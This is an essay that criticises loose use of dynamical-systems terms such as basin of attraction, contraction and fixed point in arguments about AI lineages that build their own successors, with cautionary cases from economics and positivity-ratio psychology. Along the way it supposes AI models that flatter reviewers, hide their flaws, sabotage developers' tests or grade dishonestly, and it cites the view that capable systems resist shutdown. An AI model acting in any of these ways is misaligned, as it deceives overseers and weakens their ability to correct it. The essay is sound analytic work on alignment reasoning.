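# False precision from dynamical-systems language in AI alignment arguments

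## AI systems that build their successors, and the mathematical words used about them

Successor alignment is the question of whether an AI system that helps build the next one passes on the values its developers intended. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them want. The question was long hypothetical because people did nearly all the work of building AI systems, but by 2026 AI systems were doing a sizeable share of it. A lineage is a chain of models in which each one produces, trains or designs the next. A flaw in one model's values can reach every later model in the lineage.

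Much of the writing about AI systems that build their successors borrows terms from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when the same rule of change applies repeatedly. Some authors write that good values have a "basin of attraction", or that passing values on is a "contraction" with a "fixed point", and conclude that errors will shrink from one model to the next. Others use the same terms to argue that errors will grow. Each term has an exact mathematical definition that applies only under certain conditions.

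### How much AI research AI systems do

The end point of the trend is called recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet", the company wrote, adding that the outcome is not inevitable. Values are relevant, it said, because the methods people use to secure AI systems, monitor them and shape their behaviour matter much more if those systems can fully build their successors. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, quoted the company describing how each version of Anthropic's Claude models would build the next with no human involved.

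Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" is a grade on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The 26% figure is for August 2026. In February it was below 1%, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. None of the work was graded fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

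METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published an outside estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up range widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

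These numbers measure how much of the work AI systems do and how fast capabilities grow. They don't measure what happens to a model's values when it builds its successor, and the people closest to the work say they are unsure about alignment. In a discussion of how companies might slow down together, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited that uncertainty as his reason for thinking the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

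Suppose a model is slightly too inclined to please whoever reviews its work, and its developers have it write training examples for the next model and grade that model's answers. The next model might have the same flaw. It might have a weaker version, because the first model detected the problem and helped correct it, or a stronger one, because a grader inclined to please also rewards pleasing answers. Training might also add a new flaw. The difference between these cases hardly matters after one generation but matters a great deal after many. An error that shrinks by a tenth each generation is down to about an eighth of its original size after twenty generations, while one that grows by a tenth is nearly seven times as large. Most of the disagreement about lineages is over whether errors in one generation's values shrink or grow in the next.

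### Ravines and wells

The best-known optimistic answer comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Corrigibility* (2017). He was writing about corrigible AI systems, which are disposed to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for them. He argued that an ordinary agent will prefer to build agents that share its own preferences. If it starts with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist, or get worse if later agents also fail to pass on their values correctly. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own copy is slightly wrong. Corrigibility would then mark out a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", and developers would only need to get close enough.

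He contrasted two landscapes. On a balance beam, one small misstep ends in a fall. AI systems that design further AI systems could instead be "walking along the bottom of a ravine", where the slopes on either side lead a straying walker back to the path. He said this holds only if the systems do not jump to a completely different part of the landscape, and he called the account "not at all formal". Other writers took up the wording, including Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. Harms wrote of an "attractor-basin around corrigibility", a passage that *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes and disputes.

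Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, used a very similar picture but drew a pessimistic conclusion. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that at some point an AI system's capabilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but its alignment will not carry over with them. He explained this by saying that good capabilities "form something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from many different starting points. Soares argued that systems learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many kinds of training, and that those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as many facts about counting apples rest on the laws of arithmetic. Quite different systems should therefore move towards the same competence.

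Soares called the system's goal a free parameter of the well, since competence is compatible with many goals. In his view, nothing comparably strong pulls those goals towards the ones people prefer. "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into", he wrote. He also expected the slide into competence to tend to break whatever alignment the system had before, because a more capable system has more reason to resist shutdown and other restrictions.

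The two pictures describe slightly different motions. In Christiano's, a series of systems, each designing the next, moves through the landscape. Soares had in mind a system becoming generally intelligent, in the way that humans are and chimpanzees are not. He noted that he was not talking about recursive self-improvement as such, which he regarded as only one way for this change to happen. His argument bears on lineages because successors are usually more capable than their predecessors, but it does not use generations as a unit. Both pictures share a landscape with low places that things roll into, though Christiano located good values in one of the low places and Soares located only competence there.

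### One rule for all the terms

A small example is enough to define the vocabulary. Let *e* be a model's error, a single number for how far its values lie from the intended ones. Zero is a perfect match, and the unit is arbitrary. Suppose the error of each generation determines the error of the next as follows:

e(next) = k·e + b

The number *k* multiplies the error a model inherits, and *b* is the error each generation adds, however good its predecessor was. For example, *b* could represent a fault in the training process that affects every model equally. With *k* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, an error of 10 becomes 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 in the next generation, then 8.2, then 7.56.

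The *state space* is the set of all conditions a system can be in. For a lineage, it contains all the values or dispositions a model could have. The example reduces these to a single number, zero or greater, which discards a lot of information. A model that flatters its users and a model that hides its mistakes might both have an error of 10, and the example would treat them as the same state.

The *update rule* maps one generation's state to the next's. Here it is the formula above. In a real lineage it would cover everything that happens between one model and its successor, including the data, training, tests and whatever people do to fix the problems they find.

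A *distance*, or metric, is a rule that gives every pair of states a number measuring how far apart they are. The distance must be zero only between a state and itself, it must be the same in both directions, and going through a third state must never make it shorter. In the example, the distance between a model with error 10 and a model with error 4 is 6. The error *e* is itself the distance between a model's state and the state with no error.

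A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Here, the next error equals the present one when e = k·e + b, which gives e = b/(1−k). With k = 0.8 and b = 1, the fixed point is 1/0.2 = 5. A lineage that reaches an error of 5 stays there, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.

A *stable fixed point* is one to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The fixed point at 5 is stable. If an accident in one generation raises the error to 6, the following generations have errors of 5.8, 5.64 and so on back towards 5. If an accident lowers the error to 4, it rises back towards 5. With k = 1.1 and b = 0, zero is an unstable fixed point. A model without error produces a successor without error, but an error of 0.01 becomes 0.011, then 0.0121, and keeps growing.

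A *contraction* is an update rule that multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a constant below 1, called the contraction factor. In the example, two models with errors x and y have successors with errors k·x + b and k·y + b. The *b* cancels in the difference, so the distance between the successors' errors is k times the distance between x and y. With k = 0.8, the rule is therefore a contraction for any *b*, and the gap between any two lineages shrinks by a fifth in each generation.

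Since *b* drops out of that calculation, a contraction can still leave a permanent error. Suppose one lineage starts with an error of 10 and another starts with none, both with k = 0.8 and b = 1. The first lineage's errors are 10, 9, 8.2 and 7.56, and the second's are 0, 1, 1.8 and 2.44. The gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8, 6.4 and 5.12, as the definition of a contraction requires. Both errors approach b/(1−k) = 5, which is an improvement for the first lineage but leaves the second worse than it started.

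The rule also determines how fast a lineage approaches its fixed point. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the rule shows that the distance to 5 is multiplied by *k* in each generation. A lineage that starts with an error of 10 is 5 away from the fixed point. After ten generations it is 5 × 0.8¹⁰ away, or about 0.54, so its error is about 5.54.

Other values of *k* and *b* give other histories from the same starting error of 10:

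| k | b | Error in the first four generations | Long-run error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10, 9, 8.2, 7.56 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 10, 10.5, 10.98, 11.43 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 1 | 10, 12, 14.2, 16.62 | grows without limit |

The rule in the row with k = 0.95 is a contraction, but its fixed point is 20, double the starting error. As the lineage converges to that point, it moves further from the intended values. The row with k = 1 and b = 0 matches Christiano's account of ordinary agents, in which a distortion persists without growing. In the last row, the formula b/(1−k) gives −10. The size of an error cannot be negative, so this rule has no fixed point in the state space. After ten generations the error is about 42.

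The *basin of attraction* of a stable state is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. With k = 0.8 everywhere, the basin of the fixed point at 5 is the whole state space, since every lineage ends there. For the basin to have an edge, the rule must treat small and large errors differently. Let k be 0.8 for errors below 20 and 1.1 for errors of 20 or more, with b = 1 throughout. This could happen if a model with a small error helps its developers find the flaw, while a model with a large error hides it. A lineage that starts at 19 then goes to 16.2 and keeps falling towards 5, while a lineage that starts at 21 goes to 24.1, then 27.51, and keeps growing. The basin consists of all errors below 20.

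This last rule is not a contraction, because it moves the models at 19 and 21 from 2 apart to 7.9 apart. Claiming that a rule has a basin of attraction is therefore weaker than claiming that it is a contraction. Christiano's two provisos can also be read in terms of the edge at 20. Getting "close enough" means starting inside the edge, and a jump to another part of the landscape is a disturbance large enough to carry a lineage across the edge.

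When the state has more than one dimension, a basin can be wider in some directions than in others. A commenter on the 2022 post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* guessed that the basin there is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. If so, a lineage could stay in the basin after a large error of one kind but leave it after a small error of another.

If the state is a single number and the rule is a formula, anyone can calculate where a lineage ends up. For real models, the same calculation would require a description of the states, a distance between them, an update rule, the values of *k* and *b*, and the boundary of the basin. Which of these do the arguments about successor alignment specify?

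## What false precision is, and how it persuades

False precision is wording or numbers that imply more exact knowledge than the evidence gives. For example, someone who paces out a room and reports that it is 4.37 metres long implies a measurement to the nearest centimetre, which pacing can't provide. Technical words can have the same effect. Calling the passing on of values a contraction implies that somebody has defined a distance between models' values and found that the factor *k* stays below 1, so the term is falsely precise if nobody has.

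A falsely precise claim can still be true. Errors in some lineage might really shrink by a fifth in each generation, just as the room might be 4.37 metres long. The fault is that the speaker implies more knowledge than they have. To find this fault, a reader has to ask what people have defined and measured.

### Vagueness, idealisation, metaphor and error

"Later models will probably have much the same values" is vague and hard to test, but it doesn't suggest that anyone has measured anything. "The lineage will stay in the basin of attraction of good values" sounds stronger, though the speaker may have no more evidence for it.

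An idealisation deliberately and openly leaves things out. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, give the example of an equation for population growth that treats the number of people as a continuous quantity. The real number is always whole, but in a population of millions the error is negligible. The rule e(next) = k·e + b is a much more drastic idealisation, but it isn't falsely precise as long as its users say that they chose *k* and *b* for illustration.

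A metaphor presented as a metaphor, like Christiano's ravine, is also harmless, because readers know how far to rely on it. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to draw a conclusion that only the mathematical meaning would support. The image of a ravine can suggest that small missteps correct themselves, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the writer chose the ravine's shape.

A precise claim can simply be wrong. Suppose a team defines a distance between models, measures *k* as 0.8, and later finds a bug in its code and corrects the value to 1.05. The team made a serious mistake, but other people could check its claim.

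### Mathiness in economics

Economists have argued about a similar problem. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer (2015) coined the term "mathiness" for a style that mixes words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between a word and the equation it is supposed to describe, or between a statement about a model and a statement about the world.

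Romer's example of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory. Solow's word "capital" stood for a variable in his equations, for figures in the national accounts, and for machines and buildings that anyone could see. Romer contrasted this with a 2010 paper in which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott added an input to production called "location". Economic geographers had already given that word a precise meaning, but that meaning didn't carry over because McGrattan and Prescott's equations were completely different. Their "location" had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing a person could observe. They simply asserted that a country's supply of it is proportional to its number of residents. Romer asked whether an additional 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as an additional 5-year-old, and the model gave no way to answer.

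Another of Romer's examples is a growth model by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, in which the growth rate settles at a positive value in the long run, but only under an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They therefore offered an alternative that they called observationally equivalent. Knowledge starts out limited, new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, and after it arrives the economy behaves as in the original model. Romer pointed out that the result depends on the order in which two limits are taken. An observer who waits long enough will see positive growth at any fixed rate of arrival, but if arrivals are rare enough, growth by any fixed date is close to zero. People make observations at particular dates, so data from the two economies would look quite different.

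People can easily make the same mistake about lineages. With k = 0.999 and b = 0, a lineage's error eventually shrinks to zero, but 98% of it remains after twenty generations.

Romer did not count ordinary mistakes as mathiness. A proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas required a certain fraction to be less than 1, although a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than 1. Romer wrote that anyone who does mathematics makes such oversights. He was worried that no colleague, reviewer or editor had noticed, which suggested that people had stopped reading the mathematics. He compared this to a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Readers who have wasted time on too much mathiness stop taking any mathematical paper seriously, and authors then have little reason to do the hard work of real theory.

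Romer had accused Lucas of making untethered verbal claims. The economist David Andolfatto (2015) replied that this was only an opinion, and one about English rather than mathematics. He thought it would have been more useful to criticise the model's internal logic and its ability to interpret data.

Both sides can find support in the disputed sentence. Lucas wrote that knowledge can be embodied in books, machines and other capital, and that "we know" this does not by itself produce sustained growth. According to Romer, any growth model with an increasing variety of capital goods is a counterexample. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, explained that the statement is true only in models where the return on this kind of capital eventually falls to zero, and accused Lucas of extending it to all theories and to the real world. Andolfatto saw no evidence that Lucas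 meant anything that broad.

Andolfatto is right that a badly worded sentence doesn't invalidate the model it describes. Romer accepted something similar in a later post, *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, where he wrote that he objected to invalid inferences from models, not to their assumptions or structure. But most readers take away the sentence rather than the model, so it matters whether the sentence follows from the model. Andolfatto's advice also assumes there is a model to criticise. If an argument about AI systems uses the words "basin" and "attractor" without equations, readers can examine only the wording.

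Romer blamed mathiness on academic politics, in which factions benefit from prolonging disagreements. False precision can arise without that motive, such as when a writer uses a technical term because it is vivid or because everyone else in the discussion uses it.

### A meaningless equation

Romer's worry about readers rests on the assumption that mathematics impresses people who don't check it. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, tested this assumption in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All reported having a postgraduate degree (a master's in 88% of cases) and experience reading research reports.

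Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, saying that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects", with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

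| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage was statistically significant, and so was the difference between fields. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

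But the effect is modest. Individual differences in ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, more than four times the average advantage. The medical group is too small to support any conclusion, and Eriksson acknowledged that the groups might differ in ways other than mathematical training. The equation he tested also had no meaning in its context, whereas "basin of attraction" has a meaning that might apply. Eriksson describes an earlier experiment that is closer to the case of technical vocabulary, in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. The addition made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts, while neuroscientists found them no better or slightly worse.

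Together, the two experiments make it plausible that readers who can't evaluate technical language give it some authority. They provide little evidence of how much it sways specialists arguing about their own subject. AI researchers usually know what a fixed point is, but because they also know the theorems about such terms, they may start applying the conclusions before anyone has checked that the conditions hold.

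### The critical positivity ratio

In a 2005 paper in *American Psychologist*, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and her coauthor Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They claimed the same range held for individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 other scholars had cited the paper 322 times, and Fredrickson had promised readers of her popular book on the subject a "3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life".

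The derivation began with 60 business teams of eight people each. Observers behind one-way mirrors classified what the members said in meetings, for example as positive or negative. For each team, Losada counted the statistically significant correlations between members' behaviour and called the total the team's connectivity. Connectivity averaged 32 for high-performing teams, 22 for medium ones and 18 for low ones.

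He described the emotional life of these teams with the Lorenz equations, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − βZ

Each line gives the rate at which one property of the fluid changes. The constant *r* measures, roughly, how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. For values of *r* a little above 1, the fluid settles into a steady flow, which is a stable fixed point. The steady flow becomes unstable when *r* passes a critical value:

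r(critical) = σ(σ + β + 3) / (σ − β − 1)

With σ = 10 and β = 8/3, the critical value is about 24.7368. Above it, the motion is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting conditions grow rapidly.

Losada declared that *r* was equal to a team's connectivity. In a 2004 paper he and Emily Heaphy added a formula that turns connectivity into a ratio of positive to negative emotions. One subtracts 1, subtracts a further 16, and divides by β. Fredrickson and Losada then identified flourishing with chaotic motion and put the critical value into the formula:

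(24.7368 − 1 − 16) × 3/8 = 2.9013

The arithmetic is correct, but psychology graduate student Nick Brown, mathematical physicist Alan Sokal and psychologist Harris Friedman disputed its basis.

Brown and colleagues began by showing that the number depends on arbitrary choices. The values 10 and 8/3 come from a 1962 paper on convection whose author picked them for illustration. With σ = 16 instead of 10, the equations behave much the same, but the critical positivity ratio becomes about 4.17. The formula also contains the number 16, which was only a starting value for a computer simulation. Above the critical point, this starting value doesn't affect the system's long-run behaviour, yet replacing it with 10 would move the supposed threshold for human flourishing to about 5.15.

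Brown and colleagues also asked whether the equations applied to emotions at all, and set out what a modeller must do before using equations of this type. The modeller must define the variables exactly and have reasons to think that they change with little outside influence or randomness, and according to their present values alone. The modeller must then find the particular equations and justify any constants that affect the result. The one shortcut they allowed was to guess the equations, provided that the variables are well defined and strong data then confirm the guess.

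Losada met none of these conditions, except arguably a small part of the one about definitions. He never said whether *X*, which stood for the balance between inquiry and advocacy, was a ratio or a difference. It can't be a ratio of two counts, because *X* takes negative values in the Lorenz equations. It could be a difference, but the size of a difference depends on the unit of time, which the equations don't permit. The equations also make the rate of change depend only on present values, which would mean that the people in the meetings had no memory of what happened a few minutes earlier. None of the papers showed measurements of *X*, *Y* and *Z* over time. The butterfly-shaped plots that supposedly came from the teams were simulations of the Lorenz equations with psychological labels on the axes.

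Losada offered a play on words instead of a justification. He noted that, in fluids, a key number in the model reflects the ratio of buoyancy to viscosity, and that his high-performing teams had worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere while the low-performing ones were stuck in a "viscous" one. Brown and colleagues replied that one could, by this reasoning, call a team's conversation "sparky" and predict its emotions from the physics of electrical discharge. It is similarly easy to move from an apt description of something as a landscape of wells and ravines to the assumption that it behaves like a physical system.

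### What Fredrickson withdrew and what she defended

Fredrickson and Losada formally withdrew the modelling and the predictions based on it in 2013. Losada chose not to reply to the critique, and Fredrickson wrote in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* (2013) that she had neither the expertise nor the insight to defend his mathematics by herself. She maintained that the psychological theory and the data still stood, and revised her summary to "higher is better, within bounds". In two samples of students (87 and 101 people), those who were flourishing had average positivity ratios of 3.2 and 3.4, while the rest averaged 2.3 and 2.1.

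Brown and colleagues had never disputed that a higher positivity ratio usually goes with better outcomes. But Fredrickson also wrote that the existence of tipping points "merits further test". Her evidence included a study of 595 retail employees in Portugal, which found that creativity rose with the ratio up to about 3.6 and then fell. Another study she cited found that student roommates' relationships grew only when the ratio was above 2.9.

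*The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2014) responded by distinguishing six claims that the discussion had conflated. From strongest to weakest, they are that flourishing jumps at exactly 2.9013, that it jumps somewhere around 3, that it changes rapidly around 3, that its curve bends around 3, that the curve bends somewhere, and that the curve departs from a straight line somewhere. The 2005 paper made the strongest claim, but the evidence Fredrickson cited in 2013 gave only weak support to the weakest.

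Even that support was weak. A positivity ratio has no upper limit, but the Portuguese study scored creativity from 1 to 5, so a graph of creativity against the ratio has to flatten out eventually. When Brown and colleagues replaced the ratio with the share of emotions that were positive, which contains the same information but can't exceed 1, most of the curvature disappeared.

They also found evidence against a threshold in Fredrickson and Losada's own results. A straight-line relationship could also produce two group averages on either side of 2.9. If there were a threshold at 2.9013, almost nobody in the languishing group should have been above it. Fredrickson had told them that the raw data no longer existed, so they used the published averages, group sizes and test statistics to estimate how widely individuals varied. If the ratios were normally distributed, about 36% of the people who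 were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013.

The journal that published the 2004 paper the formula came from later issued an expression of concern, a formal warning about a paper's reliability, as Retraction Watch reported in *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*. The formula's vocabulary has outlasted its mathematics. *The Role of Adolescents’ Personal and Social Resources* (2021) still describes a ratio of about 3:1 as the point where "the dynamic structure bifurcates" between languishing and flourishing, though it adds that researchers have questioned whether any ideal ratio exists. *From wisdom to efficacy* (2025) uses the ratio reasonably, treating it as a continuous measure with no cutoff and checking the results by repeating the analysis with a simple difference between positive and negative emotion.

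### Five questions for a dynamical claim

Brown and colleagues set out their conditions for equations in continuous time, but most of them also apply to a lineage, which changes in steps. Claims that errors shrink or grow also require a way to measure distance. The following questions apply to any argument of this kind, whether its conclusion is hopeful or not.

1. What is the state? Someone has to name the variables and be able to tell whether two models are in the same state. "Values" is not yet an answer. The pattern of a model's choices in a fixed set of tests could be one.

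2. What is the update rule? It has to cover whatever makes a real difference between one model and the next, including repairs by developers, or give a reason for leaving it out. It also has to say how far back the influence goes. If a successor learns from the outputs of several earlier models, its immediate predecessor's state is not enough to predict its own.

3. What is the distance? The choice can decide the answer. Suppose a model scores 10 for flattery and 1 for concealing its mistakes, and its successor scores 5 and 3. If the two flaws count equally, the total error falls from 11 to 8. If concealment counts ten times as much, it rises from 20 to 35.

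4. Which parameter has anyone estimated? This means a number from data on the system in question, with a range of uncertainty. Losada took his constants from work on fluids. A model with invented values of *k* and *b* can still show what its assumptions imply, but it can't show whether errors in real lineages shrink.

5. What observation would count against the claim? A threshold at 2.9013 ruled out large numbers of languishing people above it, so the data could contradict it. For a claim that good values have a basin of attraction, one could give a model a small flaw, have it train a series of successors, and see whether the flaw grows. A defender might then reply that the flaw must have been large enough to push the model out of the basin. Unless the defender had said beforehand where the edge was, the same reply would be available after any result.

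## Fixed points: existing, being stable and being good

A writer can define a lineage's states and update rule properly and still read too much into the term "fixed point". Saying that a lineage has a fixed point means only that the update rule leaves some state unchanged. The claims that there is only one such state, that lineages move towards it and that it is a good place to end up are each separate, though easy to assume.

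### Four claims in one phrase

If every model copies its values perfectly into its successor, every set of values is a fixed point. This includes the values of a model that flatters everyone and those of a model that sabotages its developers' tests.

A rule can also have a few fixed points of very different merit. Suppose that several AI graders help to train each generation and that a fraction *p* of them is honest. Each new grader learns from three old ones, chosen at random, and behaves like the majority. The chance that at least two of the three are honest gives the next fraction:

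p(next) = 3p² − 2p³

This rule has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. If 60% of the graders are honest at the start, the share rises to 64.8%, 71.6% and 80.3%, and approaches 100%. If 40% are honest, it falls to 35.2%, 28.4% and 19.7%, and approaches zero. The rule has two stable states, one in which all graders are honest and one in which none are.

Even if there is only one fixed point, lineages need not approach it. Suppose *s* measures how readily a model refuses requests, on a scale from 0 to 10. If developers always overcorrect, so that s(next) = 10 − s, the only fixed point is 5, but a lineage that starts at 3 alternates between 3 and 7 forever.

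A process can also converge to a bad end point. Under the earlier rule with k = 0.95 and b = 1, every lineage converges to an error of 20.

Existence is often the easiest of the four claims to prove. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point whenever a continuous rule maps a closed, bounded, convex region into itself ("convex" means that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it). The proof is short when the state is a single number from 0 to 10. At 0, the next state can't be lower than the present one, and at 10 it can't be higher. The next state minus the present one is therefore at least zero at 0 and at most zero at 10, and since this difference changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere. This proof doesn't show where a lineage goes over time. Banach's theorem also guarantees uniqueness and convergence, but it requires the rule to be a contraction.

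A fixed point may not even exist if the conditions aren't met. Errors that grow by 1 in every generation have no upper bound and no fixed point. Harris's mathematical model of AI lineages has no fixed point either, because no state in it ever recurs.

### What Arrow and Debreu proved

Economists have had to separate these claims in general equilibrium theory, which studies how all the markets in an economy affect one another. An equilibrium here is a set of prices at which demand matches supply for every good. Léon Walras published the first general mathematical analysis of it in 1874, according to *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1974). John Geanakoplos recounts in an article about Kenneth Arrow for the Econometric Society that Walras suggested informally that an equilibrium would always exist, because the economy would reach one by trial and error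 if prices rose wherever there was too much demand and fell elsewhere. Walras inferred existence from convergence, which he had not proved.

In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) proved that an equilibrium exists, and their proof did not rely on convergence. Their model combined production, exchange and consumption, and they assumed less about technologies and tastes than Abraham Wald had in earlier proofs. The mathematics came partly from game theory. HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* traces it from Brouwer's theorem to a generalisation by Shizuo Kakutani, which John Nash used in 1950 to show that games have equilibria.

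Arrow and Debreu treated the economy as a kind of game. Each consumer chooses the best bundle of goods they can afford, and each firm chooses its most profitable plan. An imaginary extra player chooses prices to maximize the total value of excess demand (demand minus supply). A rule then replaces every player's choice with a best reply to the others' choices. At a fixed point of this rule, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. No good can be in excess demand there, because the imaginary player would have chosen a higher price for it.

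The replacement rule exists only for the proof. Real prices follow some other rule, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that rule leads to the equilibrium. If the theorem's conditions don't hold, an equilibrium may not exist at all. In *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, Border constructed economies that each violate just one condition of an existence theorem and have no equilibrium.

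Showing that an equilibrium is good required a separate proof, which Geanakoplos summarises. Suppose some other allocation of goods were better for every consumer. At the equilibrium prices, each consumer's share of it must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already. The whole allocation would then cost more than everyone's income combined, so the economy can't provide it. There is therefore no way to make everyone better off than they are at the equilibrium. This is a modest kind of merit, since an equilibrium can have it even when one person owns nearly everything.

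### An economy that circles its equilibrium

By the end of the 1950s, economists had proved that prices converge in several special cases, such as an economy with only two goods, or one in which all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price increases demand for every other good. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave the first examples in which prices, driven by consumers' own choices, fail to converge to any equilibrium.

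The simplest has three goods and three consumers. The first consumer owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Call the prices p₁, p₂ and p₃. The first consumer has an income of p₁ and buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each good they want, which leaves p₂/(p₁ + p₂) of good 1 for sale. The third consumer wants to buy p₃/(p₁ + p₃) of it. The excess demand for good 1 is therefore

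p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

and the formulas for goods 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. Scarf assumed that each price changes at a rate equal to its good's excess demand, which makes Walras's groping precise. When all three prices are equal, every excess demand is ½ − ½ = 0. Apart from scaling all prices up or down together, this is the only equilibrium.

Scarf then showed that two quantities never change as the prices move. One is the sum of the squared prices, which stays constant because consumers always spend exactly what they earn. The other is the product of the three prices, which can be checked by substituting the formulas and cancelling terms. Suppose the prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 3, so the equilibrium they would have to reach is 1, 1, 1. The product of the prices at that equilibrium is 1, but the starting product is 0.28 and can't change, so the prices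 circle the equilibrium for ever without reaching it.

These consumers are unusual because they won't substitute one good for another, whatever the prices. Scarf then built examples without that feature, in which prices near the equilibrium move away from it and end up in a repeating cycle. The instability didn't depend on precisely chosen numbers, and he thought it was "a relatively common phenomenon". He offered three interpretations: real markets might cycle this way, the assumed rule for prices might be wrong, or real consumers might not have such tastes.

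*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) describes a laboratory test of the price rule in a market based on Scarf's economy. People traded by making and accepting offers, so no central rule set the prices. Average prices in each period still converged where Scarf's model predicted convergence and otherwise circled in the predicted direction. But Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one way of adjusting prices and stable under another, so calling a fixed point stable only makes sense if the rule is specified.

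### What rational consumers leave open

Assuming that every consumer chooses rationally does not exclude such cases, as Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed in 1973 and 1974. Under that assumption and the usual technical ones, total excess demand changes continuously with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and always has a total value of zero. It need not have any other properties. For any function with these three, there is an economy of rational consumers, with at least as many consumers as goods, whose excess demand matches that function exactly, except possibly at prices very close to zero.

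Under Scarf's price rule, excess demand determines how prices move, so prices can follow almost any pattern. There can be many equilibria, and prices can cycle around all of them. The theorem shows that anyone who claims that an equilibrium is unique or stable has to add an assumption, such as gross substitutability, and defend it. It doesn't show that real economies have many equilibria or that their prices cycle.

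The gap matters in practice, for example when a government redistributes wealth and leaves the market to find a new equilibrium. *Still Dead After All These Years* (1999) points out that this plan assumes a unique and stable equilibrium. If there are several, the market might go to the wrong one. If the desired one is unstable, the market might never reach it or might leave it after a small shock.

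One response was to calculate equilibria directly. Fukiharu and Imamura (2009), in *Scarf Instability and Production*, write that Scarf's paper seems to have ended the stability debate of the 1950s, and that his work led to an algorithm for computing equilibrium prices. Economists now routinely use models that compute equilibria to evaluate policies. These models find an equilibrium but don't show that a market would reach it.

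Frank Hahn, Takashi Negishi, Franklin Fisher and others studied economies in which people trade before prices have settled. Truthout's *Whatever Happened to Stability Analysis* explains that these models converge under weaker conditions, but that trading changes what people own. The equilibrium an economy reaches therefore depends on the path it took.

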